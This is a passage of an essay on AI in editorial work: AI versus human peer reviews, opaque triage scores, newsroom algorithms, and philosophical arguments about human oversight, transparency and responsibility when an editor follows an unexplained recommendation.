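King and Worthington find that AI reviews are not clearly worse than human ones. If they were, editors could reasonably ignore them, and tracing them would matter less. The study collected 124 papers that university researchers had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. These papers had 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high, so the AI was compared against a much higher standard than the average journal report.

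Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the human experts and no tools, and once with instructions written for it and access to web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which was which. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviewers' rate.

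An AI judge may simply prefer text written by AI. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The human judges are a further safeguard against this bias. Some of the papers date from 2019, so the model may also have learned from research published after the experts wrote their reviews. King and Worthington tested for this too.

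The result is impressive, but it concerns advice to authors. The service told its reviewers to be comprehensive and not to consider whether a paper suited a particular journal, which a triage editor has to decide. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers, or how science would be affected if journals generally relied on them.

Other comparisons had different results. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. King and Worthington report that this comparison covered 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, and that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. *Just Ask the Model* adds that the AI reviews focused less on interpretation and originality.

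*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) took 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, half of them accepted, and compared their 77 human reviews with new ones by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The result was closer in a study by the developers of CMU Paper Reviewer, who had scientists judge every point in reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of the papers.

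Some of the disagreement is probably due to progress in the models, since King and Worthington used a more recent one than the other researchers. Some also comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Several human reviewers with different backgrounds will raise a wider variety of points than one model, so they do better when researchers count different points. When people rate reviews instead, the ones that look thorough do better. Kim and colleagues found that area chairs at ICML gave higher ratings to longer reviews, and they cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred reviews padded with useless text. AI reviews are often long, as the respondents at AAAI-26 complained, so ratings may overstate their quality.

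The best current models probably write more thorough and accurate comments than most human reviewers. They seem weaker at judging whether a paper is original or important, which often decides whether it is accepted. Knowing that their comments are better on average also doesn't help an editor identify which ones are wrong.

### Algorithms and hidden AI in newsrooms

News editors get feedback much faster than journal editors because they can see whether readers click on a story. Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, used clicks to compare an editor with an algorithm in a field experiment at a German news site. Some readers saw stories chosen by the editor, and others saw the algorithm's personalised selection. On average, the algorithm's selection attracted more clicks, but the editor did relatively better with readers about whom the algorithm had little data.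 Peukert and colleagues calculate that having the editor choose for some readers and the algorithm for others would produce more clicks than either alone.

Such a combination divides the readers between the editor and the algorithm, so the editor doesn't have to understand or approve what the algorithm chooses. This may work well for clicks, but an editor may put an important story about a local court at the top of the page knowing that few people will open it, which is a mistake if judged by clicks. If a newsroom recorded the purpose of the ranking and when editors overrode it, it could distinguish deliberate choices like this from poor guesses about what readers want.

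Some of the software's influence never appears in such a record. In work presented at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference, Xiao and colleagues describe journalists who keep their use of AI private. Their editors are in the same position as a journal editor who receives an unlabelled review written by a chatbot. If a reporter asked a chatbot which of five leads was worth following, the news editor would see only the resulting story and have no reason to ask about the other four leads.

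## Must an editor understand a recommendation to oversee it?

A news editor who never learns that a chatbot picked a lead cannot oversee the choice. A journal editor who sees a triage score of 34 is in a better position, because she knows that software has advised her and she is free to ignore the advice. But she may not know why the score is low, and philosophers disagree about whether she needs to.

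To oversee a recommendation, an editor must be able to notice when it is wrong and override it. She also needs reasons for doubt that arise more often when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. An editor who simply overrode every tenth recommendation would sometimes be correct, but she would hardly be overseeing them.

An editor's power to override a recommendation depends on her authority, her workload and the design of the screen, so none of the six types of opacity takes it away. Intrinsic opacity, where nobody can put the grounds for a recommendation into words, makes errors harder to notice, but only if she can't check the recommendation some other way. Intentional opacity can be worse, because a vendor that hides its test results along with its model leaves her no reason to trust the tool more on one kind of manuscript than on another. Unwitting opacity has the same effect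 if nobody at the journal realises that the vendor tested the tool only on clinical trials. The other three types concern information that somebody could present better, so they are easier to fix, at least when nobody wants to keep it hidden.

### The case for understanding

Suppose a triage tool and an editor each choose between review and desk rejection. The tool is right 80% of the time and the editor 75%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 35 of 100 manuscripts. The tool will be right in 20 of those cases (0.8 × 25) and the editor in 15 (0.2 × 75). If the editor knows nothing else about a disagreement, she should side with the tool every time. She then gets 80 decisions right, as many as the tool would alone.

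An editor who was right 85% of the time would be right in 17 of 29 disagreements with the tool, so she should always side with herself and the tool would add nothing. In both cases, the editor can only follow the tool in every disagreement or in none, but knowing the grounds for its recommendations could help her do better. If the grounds let the first editor recognise ten of the 15 disagreements in which the tool was wrong, and she followed it in the others, she would get 90 decisions right.

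The editor also needs grounds to tell an unusual manuscript from an ordinary one, because a tool's track record describes only the manuscripts that went into it. Suppose nearly all of those were experiments, and the next submission is a study of one patient with a rare memory disorder. The editor can see that the paper is unusual for her journal, but a score alone doesn't show whether the tool handled it sensibly. If the screen gives "no control group" as the main fault, she can see that the tool applied a standard meant for experiments.

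The author needs reasons too. Van de Poel writes that authors have a right to know why a journal rejected their work, and that the reasons should be good ones. If the stated reason is that a tool with an 80% record advised rejection, an author can dispute only the statistic. If the stated reason is that her paper is not about memory, she can reply that consolidation is a memory process. Similarly, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj writes in Times Higher Education that human reviewers have biases but authors can question and persuade them, and he asks what it would mean to persuade a bot.

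Van de Poel describes two conditions for meaningful human control. People must be able to trace crucial decisions to at least one human, and the process must respond to the right kinds of reasons. An editor who signs a rejection because of an unexplained score of 34 meets the first condition and may well fail the second. Van de Poel says that someone who supervises the system or designs its rules can also exercise control, so he doesn't conclude that a person must approve every output. A person in the loop who lacks time, information or competence has very little control.

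### Oversight that exists only on paper

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and concludes that the evidence mostly contradicts the common policy assumption that a person with the final say will catch a tool's mistakes. Twenty of the policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. Under those seven, overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it.

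Green argues that these requirements either don't improve decisions or are very hard to meet. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants the tool had recommended releasing. Explanations don't solve the problem, because they can increase trust in wrong advice, as several of the experiments on over-reliance also found.

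Green's second charge is that such policies make bad tools look acceptable. An agency with an unreliable algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, so nobody has to fix or withdraw the algorithm. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a score that predicted reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it may not change any sentence, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

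The same objection applies to a publisher that says a triage tool improves decisions but also assures authors that the tool never affects the outcome. The tool could save time without changing any decisions, but probably only if editors read the manuscripts less closely.

Some regulators warn in their guidance that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision counts as automated. This gives an office a reason to want more overrides, whether or not they are correct. If an editor overrode a tenth of the 80%-accurate tool's advice at random, she would reverse eight correct recommendations for every two she fixed, and correct decisions would fall from 80 to 74 out of 100.

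Green's conclusion about human ability is probably too sweeping for editorial work. Much of his evidence comes from policing, courts and laboratory tasks, and he cites a child-welfare service in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about people who outperform the AI also gives some hope for editors working in their own speciality. But the charge of legitimising bad tools applies whenever a publisher promises oversight without having tested whether its editors catch mistakes, even if those editors are capable.

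He proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case before anyone used the tool. A publisher has no electorate, but it could present the same kind of evidence to its editorial board. For example, it could plant wrong recommendations in a trial and report how many the editors rejected.

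### The case for tested reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium treats mood disorders remains uncertain. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. They could have given patients convincing reasons for the operation, but it took clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong. An editor should therefore be cautious about a convincing explanation of a score when nobody has tested how often the tool is right.

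Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this argument for medical AI. Under their view, *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with real data.
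- They test whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how they built it. For a triage tool, they might check whether reformatting the references changes the score.
- The system and its methods have a record of successes and failures.
- Experts judge the system and its results.

They also argue that explanations can't remove opacity. To explain an opaque model, an analyst typically uses a second program that displays, for example, a heat map of important regions. The user now believes she understands the model, but she has no better reason to trust the second program than the first. If she asks for an explanation of the second program too, she will have the same problem with whatever produces that explanation.

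This argument holds against explanations an editor must take on trust, such as a list of influential words, but not against those she can check in the manuscript.

Durán and Jongsma are also less opposed to transparency than their main argument suggests. They say reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that many commentators questioned whether reliabilism is a good alternative to transparency.

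The distinction between believing a result and acting on it is useful. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. Similarly, two editors could agree that a study is probably too small to be conclusive, but one might reject it while the other publishes it because the disease is rare.

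An editor can use a sufficiently detailed record of a tool's reliability to decide when to doubt it, even if she doesn't understand how it works. Suppose the tool that is right 80% of the time is right about 90% of experimental papers, which make up two thirds of submissions, and 60% of the rest. An editor who is right 75% of the time on both kinds should follow the tool on experimental papers and her own judgment on the rest. She would then get 85% of decisions right without seeing any explanations. The first argument for understanding therefore shows only that she needs information about the particular case, and the type of manuscript may supply enough of it.

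### Are people held to a lower standard?

People's reasons for their decisions are partly hidden too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI overestimate how well people can account for their own decisions. A loan officer may form a view within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then justify it by her finances. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it. Such reasons can be useful and sincere without describing what produced the decision. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

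Peer reviewers also disagree with one another a great deal. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.17. Kappa is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If each reviewer recommends accepting half of all papers, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, and on 58.5% with a kappa of 0.17.

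More recent evidence on research grants suggests that disagreement between reviewers would be hard to fix by choosing them differently. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors associated with agreement had only small effects. Disagreement can also be useful. An editor may choose a statistician and a sleep researcher because they will notice different things.

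Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever makes the decision. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their case in two premises and rejects it. The premises are that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that such AI should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

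The second premise is weaker. Reviewers do conceal their reasons, but that may mean journals should ask more of reviewers rather than less of software. Zerilli and colleagues' own principle can also justify asking more of the software. They deny that an algorithm's wide reach is a special reason for strictness, since a supreme court's rulings also affect millions of people, and say that high stakes call for a high standard in both cases. But a reviewer prejudiced against qualitative research affects a few papers a year, while a triage tool with the same prejudice could affect every such paper at 200 journals, so by their principle the tool needs closer examination than the reviewer.

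Even the philosophers who think people ask too much of algorithms support some right to an explanation. They object mainly to demands to see a system's internal workings. They would have the system disclose how much weight it gave to each factor, or what would have changed the result. An editor who sees only a score of "34" gets neither, so they would want her to have more.

### An image detector and a novelty score

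Suppose a cell-biology journal uses a detector that flags figures for image manipulation but doesn't mark the suspect region. The vendor can't explain how the detector works. For two years, staff have asked for the original files after every flag and recorded the outcome.

| Type of image | Flags | Confirmed by the originals | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gels | 360 | 344 | 96% |
| Muscle tissue under a microscope | 40 | 16 | 40% |
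| All | 400 | 360 | 90% |

The editor can oversee this detector without understanding it. She should take a flag on a gel very seriously and be much more doubtful about one on muscle tissue. The regular pattern of muscle fibres may cause the software to make mistakes, but she doesn't need to know that. With only 40 flags, the true figure for muscle tissue could plausibly be from about 26% to 55%, still far below the figure for gels.

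The record justifies asking the author for the originals but not rejecting the paper, because 16 of the authors with flagged gels had done nothing wrong. The author can answer the accusation without knowing what triggered it, since her files will settle the matter. But the journal has to keep checking the detector, because a new version may perform differently, and the old record is no evidence of how well the detector handles kinds of images missing from that record.

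Now suppose another tool rates originality from 0 to 100. To calculate its error rate, the journal needs to know which papers were original, and it could judge that in several ways. Say it checks 100 papers with low scores. Past editors considered 80 of them unoriginal, a panel of reviewers considers 55 unoriginal, and 60 attracted few citations over the next five years. The tool's error rate is then 20%, 45% or 40%, depending on the standard. More data would make each figure more precise but wouldn't show which one measures originality.

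A large panel would at least give a stable answer. Bornmann and colleagues also report a mean of 0.34 for measures of agreement based on correlation. If that is the reliability of one reviewer's judgement, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the average ratings of two panels of *k* reviewers each:

0.34*k* / (1 + 0.34(*k* − 1)).

If one reviewer's reliability is 0.34, the combined judgement of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.61, and it takes 18 to reach 0.9. The 0.34 comes from assessments of manuscripts in general, so the figure for originality could be quite different. But a consistent panel can still be wrong. Original work sometimes conflicts with established opinion, and van de Poel lists a preference for papers that fit the existing paradigm among the biases that software could learn from past editorial decisions. The tool may therefore be least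 trustworthy on the papers where judging originality matters most. A low rate of factual mistakes, such as King and Worthington found in AI reviews, would not remove this worry.

Reliability can therefore replace reasons with the image detector, but not with the novelty score. If the tool instead reports that an earlier paper used the same design to test the same hypothesis, the editor can read that paper and decide whether the new one adds enough. The author can reply that the earlier study tested children. Both need reasons that bear on the manuscript's merits and that they can weigh themselves. They don't need to know how the software calculated a score of 30, or even whether the earlier paper affected it. The causes of the score matter when the question is whether the tool systematically favours, say, well-known universities.

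How the journal uses the score also matters. If the score only sets the order in which the editor reads submissions, and she reads all of them promptly, a mistaken 30 delays a paper by a few days. The same mistake could lose the author a publication if the journal desk-rejects every paper scoring below 40.

### When a partial trace reassures too much

An editor who sees three influential words and a neat time stamp may feel that somebody has already checked the recommendation. This is a risk of showing editors only some of the grounds, though a journal might reasonably think that better than showing none. The false sense of security that Green describes and the misleading heat map that Durán and Jongsma discuss both suggest this risk, but neither shows that it occurs in editorial offices. With PaperTrail, a more detailed display made people trust the model less, which suggests that the opposite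 may also happen.

A trial could test this by planting two kinds of error. For example, it could include 40 recommendations that misjudge a manuscript's scope, which an editor could detect from the highlighted words, and 60 that describe an outdated version of the file, which an editor could not detect that way.

| What editors see | Scope errors caught, of 40 | Version errors caught, of 60 | Total caught |
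|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Score and highlighted words | 32 | 18 | 50 |

Here the partial trace helps editors catch the errors it covers but makes them less careful about the others, so they catch fewer errors overall. If most planted errors concerned scope, the same behaviour would make the trace look beneficial. The trial would therefore need to report scope and version errors separately and plant each about as often as it occurs in practice. It should also record whether editors opened the manuscript, because opening it less often would be direct evidence that they were checking less carefully. A third group could see the highlighted words with a note that nobody had checked the file version. If that group caught as many version errors as the editors who saw only the score, the note would be enough to prevent the harm.

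Managers could also become complacent, which a trial of individual editors would not detect. A publisher might stop measuring a tool's error rate once the vendor adds an explanation panel, or buy a less accurate tool because it has one. Purchasing records and audit schedules from before and after the panel was added would show whether publishers do this, particularly if other publishers kept using the same tool without it.

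## Who is responsible when an editor follows an unexplained recommendation?

If neither a publisher nor its editors check how often a triage tool is wrong, authors suffer the consequences of its mistakes. An author who discovers a mistake will want somebody to answer for it, but it can be hard to hold anyone responsible, because several people may be able to say truthfully that the mistake was not theirs alone.

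### One wrong rejection and four parties

Suppose the psychology journal uses the neural network that displays only a score. An editor sees a score of 34 beside the sleep manuscript and rejects the manuscript fifty seconds later without opening the file. The author appeals, and two independent experts find the study sound and well within the journal's scope. When she asks why the journal rejected it, the editor can only say that the score was low, and nobody can explain to her why it was low.

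The journal investigates and learns more:

- The vendor had tested the tool on papers that experienced editors considered worth reviewing. The tool scored 10% of them below 40 in general, but 30% of those that borrowed vocabulary from a neighbouring field, as the sleep manuscript does.
- The publisher received these results before it bought the tool, and filed them without telling its journals.
- The journal's editor-in-chief set the threshold at 40 and gave each editor two hours to triage 40 submissions.

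Asking who is responsible involves at least five questions, and each party has a different answer to them.

| | What it did to cause the rejection | What it could have known | How it could have prevented the rejection | What it must give reasons for | What it must put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Rejected the paper unread | That the paper was sound | By opening the file | This decision | How he uses scores |
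| Journal | Set the threshold and the workload | That editors were rejecting papers within a minute | By requiring editors to read low-scoring papers | Its procedure | The rejection itself |
| Publisher | Bought the tool and filed the test results | That the tool undervalued such papers | By passing on the results | The purchase | The lack of warning to its journals |
| Vendor | Built a tool with this weakness | The weakness, but not this particular error | By fixing it or showing a warning on the screen | How it trained and tested the tool | The tool |

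If any one of the four had acted differently, the paper would probably have gone to review. Each can therefore blame the other three, but this doesn't reduce anyone's blame to a quarter, because a person who ignores a warning is no less at fault when somebody else ignores it too.

Only the journal can reopen the paper, so it should also do that immediately, without first settling who is to blame, even if the vendor later turns out to be most at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, which mainly concerns who must pay for harm, and so overlook the duty to answer for what happened. The author probably cares more about getting a review and an honest answer than about who is to blame.

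### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible. As Matthias (2004) describes them in *The responsibility gap*, the person must know the particular facts surrounding the action, and be able to decide freely and choose among suitable alternatives.

The editor could have found out whether the paper deserved review, which was the fact that mattered, by reading it. He seems to fail the knowledge condition because he did not know why the tool gave the paper a 34, but he knew that he had no explanation, and that was a good reason to look. He would have a better excuse if he had followed a paper-mill warning based on other publishers' confidential records, since he could not have checked those.

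Whether the editor meets the control condition depends more on his working day than on the software. Suppose eight of his 40 submissions scored below 40. Reading those eight for ten minutes each would have taken 80 of his 120 minutes and left 75 seconds for each of the others, most of which were going to reviewers anyway, so he had time to avoid the mistake. If the journal had given him only half an hour, he would have had less than four minutes for each of the eight, even if he had ignored the rest. He would still have made the decision, but much more of the responsibility would belong to whoever set the schedule.

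Opacity affects the other parties differently. The vendor couldn't predict this manuscript's score, but it had measured the pattern of errors that this mistake fit. The publisher never sent the test results to the editor-in-chief, so she couldn't take them into account. That hindered her more than the neural network's complexity did, and it would have been much easier to fix.

### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it more common for harm to occur without anyone answering for it. She described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

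The best-known obstacle to assigning responsibility is the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a computer system that the people closest to the harm may not have made the important decisions. Separate teams write parts of a program, which depends on other companies' programs and on hardware that can fail. Machine learning adds more groups, who define the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it. A vendor may also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If that model learned the word "consolidation" mainly from news about company mergers, its engineers contributed to the rejection of the sleep manuscript without having heard of the journal.

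Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harm as a technical challenge that people can address. Good records would help identify who contributed to the harm, but they would not show what each contributor owed the author, which depends on the contributor's role and what others could reasonably expect of them.

The other three barriers concern the excuses that people give:

- People treat errors, or "bugs", as an unavoidable part of software. Machine learning makes this more plausible, because a model that is right 94% of the time is expected to be wrong in the other 6% of cases. The vendor could describe the 34 as one of these expected errors. But it had measured a specific weakness, and somebody decided that the tool was good enough to sell anyway.
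- People blame the computer. An editor who writes that "the system rejected your paper" does this. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet helps to cause the harm but intends nothing.
- Software companies keep ownership of their products while denying liability for them, often in the terms that customers accept when they install the software.

Cooper and colleagues also ask who is owed an account when a system makes more errors for one group than for others. The author of the sleep manuscript appealed, but the tool may have led the journal to reject similar papers whose authors never complained. The journal could search its log for those papers. If it reviews only hers, the other authors will get no remedy because they didn't know there was anything to ask about.

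### A gap that nobody can fill

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to identify those responsible. Matthias makes the stronger claim that nobody may be responsible. He argues that, traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one with a flaw. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. This arrangement fails when the machine learns, because neither party can predict its behaviour.

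One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. If nobody had enough control over the outcome, it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He adds that knowing that, say, 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't help, because that doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors.

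The argument is weaker for the triage tool because the tool doesn't learn between updates, so the vendor could and did test each version before release. Matthias also considers having an expert check every output. He rejects this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer because it is meant for places that have no expert, but at a journal, the editor is an expert.

But he also remarks that if every machine could have an expert supervisor, nobody would need the machines. Triage has the same problem, because the tool saves time mainly when editors read less closely.

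### Adopting the tool is also a decision

Even if nobody could have predicted the 34, people chose to buy the tool, set the threshold and let a score lead to rejection, and they can give reasons for those choices. The European University Institute Library's guide, *Accountability in peer review and responsibility*, also holds that responsibility must fall on the individuals and institutions that allow a tool's use, since the algorithm cannot bear it.

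Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly advertising its dangers, but considers this separate from responsibility for what the lift did. He also doubts that a safer alternative always exists, and thinks most people would not want to give up tasks such as planetary exploration and automated diagnosis.

Journals have alternatives. Editors handled triage without such tools for decades, and a cautious journal could use the score only to decide which papers to read first. A sharp rise in submissions makes these options more expensive, but rejecting them to save money is still the publisher's choice.

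The reply has a limit. Suppose the publisher's journals receive 500 papers a year that deserve review and borrow their vocabulary from a neighbouring field. Given the test results, the publisher could expect about 150 of them to score below 40, but it couldn't know which ones. It can answer for exposing authors to that risk, but the editor is the one who can answer for a bad judgement of this manuscript, because he could have read it.

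This division leaves no obvious gap in responsibility in the invented case. A gap could arise if the vendor had tested the tool properly, the publisher had passed on the results, and the editor had read the paper but reasonably trusted a score that was wrong. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxation and insurance. A journal could similarly offer a new review whenever a score contributed to a mistaken rejection, without requiring the author to show fault.

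### Blame for the nearest person

When responsibility is unclear, an organisation under pressure may also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

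Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers had accidentally left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank. This misled them into shutting off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters and the control room gave operators incorrect information.

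Elish finds a similar problem in the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A vendor's contract may have the same effect if it states that the final decision always rests with the editor, because every wrong rejection then counts as the editor's mistake.

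The editor in the invented case had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since he could have opened the file, so he deserves some of the blame. It would be unfair for him to take all of it while the publisher kept the unforwarded test results out of the discussion.

The journal's log could encourage this. It records the editor's account and the fifty seconds, but not the meeting where somebody allotted two hours for 40 papers. An auditor who starts with the log will identify the editor at once and may stop there. This is a practical reason to keep records of how the publisher chose the tool and how the journal set the workload.

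Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. A private appeal to a journal may allow more time for a fair investigation than a scandal on social media would.

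The software also gets credit for work done by the people around it. An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that these people continuously correct a system's errors and that others then attribute the resulting reliability to the AI. Suppose a triage tool makes 20 mistakes in 100 recommendations and the editors catch 12 of them without rejecting any correct advice. The office makes 92 correct decisions. If the vendor advertises 92% accuracy, it credits the tool with the editors' corrections, and a manager may conclude that the journal needs fewer editors.

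### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers try to prevent responsibility gaps by setting conditions for how people design and use a system. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) developed two such conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, in response to the debate about autonomous weapons. Van de Poel's conditions for editorial software closely resemble them.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. The more closely a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, the better it tracks them.

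For triage, the relevant reasons include whether a study is sound and whether it belongs in the journal. Suppose an analyst changes "consolidation" to "memory consolidation" throughout the sleep manuscript, and the score rises from 34 to 58. She then restores the original wording and ruins the study by removing its comparison group, but the score falls only from 34 to 33. The tool barely responds to a serious flaw in the study, yet it responds strongly to a wording change that shouldn't matter.

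A tool also can't respond to information it never receives. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to take in. An editor can take into account that the journal is planning a special issue on sleep, but the tool can't unless someone has designed it to.

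However, the condition applies to the people and software together. If the editor had read the paper and overruled the score, the journal's decision would have tracked the right reasons even though the tool did not. By rejecting the paper in fifty seconds, he removed the only part of the process that could have responded to those reasons.

*Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, observes that somebody has to decide whose reasons count in clinical software. The same applies to editorial tools. A publisher may want quick decisions and fewer papers under review, and the tool could serve those aims very well while failing authors.

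Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's *tracing* condition requires that the outcome lead back to a designer or operator who understands what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Recording a name in a log is not enough to meet this condition.

The log of the sleep manuscript identifies an editor, which is enough for a trace in the ordinary sense. But the editor, who accepts that rejecting papers is his job, does not know the tool's weaknesses. The vendor's engineers know the weaknesses but regard rejections as the journal's business. The publisher's purchasing manager had the test results but never thought about their effect on authors. The condition fails because no one person has all the necessary understanding.

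The journal could meet this requirement by appointing one senior editor to study the test results, monitor the rejections and answer for the tool's use. She would need the authority to change the threshold or switch the tool off. Otherwise, she would take the blame for a system she couldn't control. Her workload would also have to be manageable. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that some systems work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. One person could probably supervise triage at a single journal, but could hardly do so at 200.

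### Judgements that nobody owns

Reviewers create a similar problem when they submit opinions that they cannot defend. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls a judgement unowned if AI has shaped it and no accountable person or institution is prepared to answer for it. A disclosure form that only asks whether a reviewer used AI doesn't reveal whether a judgement is unowned. A reviewer who forms her own view and uses a chatbot to correct her English would have to tick the same box as one who submits the chatbot's objections without understanding them.

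Where an objection came from doesn't determine who is responsible for it either. If a reviewer reads in a model's output that the sleep study tested its groups at different times, checks the methods section, decides that this is a serious problem and defends her view to the author, Ye would accept the criticism as hers. But a reviewer who copied the same sentence without checking it would leave an almost identical record. A trace can show where a judgement came from and how it changed, but not whether the reviewer has taken responsibility for it.

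Ye therefore proposes ownership checkpoints, where a person must be able to explain a judgement, endorse it, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. In peer review, these could cover the assessment of novelty, the identification of weaknesses and the final recommendation. A journal could, for example, ask the reviewer to name the closest earlier study, say which weakness matters most and explain why it justifies rejection rather than revision. The journal would not need a record of every prompt.

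Nobody would have passed any of the three tests when the sleep manuscript was rejected. The editor had no view of the manuscript's novelty, could not name a weakness and had only the score to support his decision. If the form had required one sentence about a weakness, he would have had a reason to open the paper.

A checkpoint can fail because a reviewer could ask the chatbot to answer those questions too. Editors could make this harder by occasionally phoning reviewers to discuss their reviews. Taking ownership of a judgement doesn't make it correct either, since a reviewer can sincerely defend a bad objection. And a signature from somebody who had no time to think would create another crumple zone.

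Ye's workshop position paper illustrates its argument with two cases but doesn't test the checkpoints. The other case concerns journalists, who may fully stand behind a story but hide their use of AI because colleagues would see it as laziness. Detailed traces could make them hide it more carefully. Ye therefore wants people to be able to disclose AI use without automatically losing credit, and wants institutions to have procedures for correcting mistakes. This is sensible for reviewers too, because an editor can't ask whether anyone checked an AI-generated objection if the reviewer is afraid to admit that it came from AI.

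### Who decides, who knows and who answers

The journalists in Ye's example still answer for their stories, but software may have changed how much they decide. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) examine this change in *FAccT-Checked*, a review of 209 publications and other records, mostly on journalism and AI. They divide editorial authority into three parts. *Decision rights* are the power to choose what appears and how. *Epistemic warrant* is the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, which journalists earn through their training and methods of verification. *Responsibility* is the duty to answer for the result.

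In a traditional newsroom, a news editor usually chooses a story, relies on reporters who have checked it, and answers for it if it is wrong. AI can separate choosing, checking and answering for a story. Suppose a reporter asks a language model for an angle on a hospital closure, and it suggests presenting the closure as a plan to save money. The draft matches the newspaper's usual style, so the editor assumes somebody has checked it as carefully as usual. She still has the right to decide and the duty to answer for the story, but she is trusting a framing that nobody verified.

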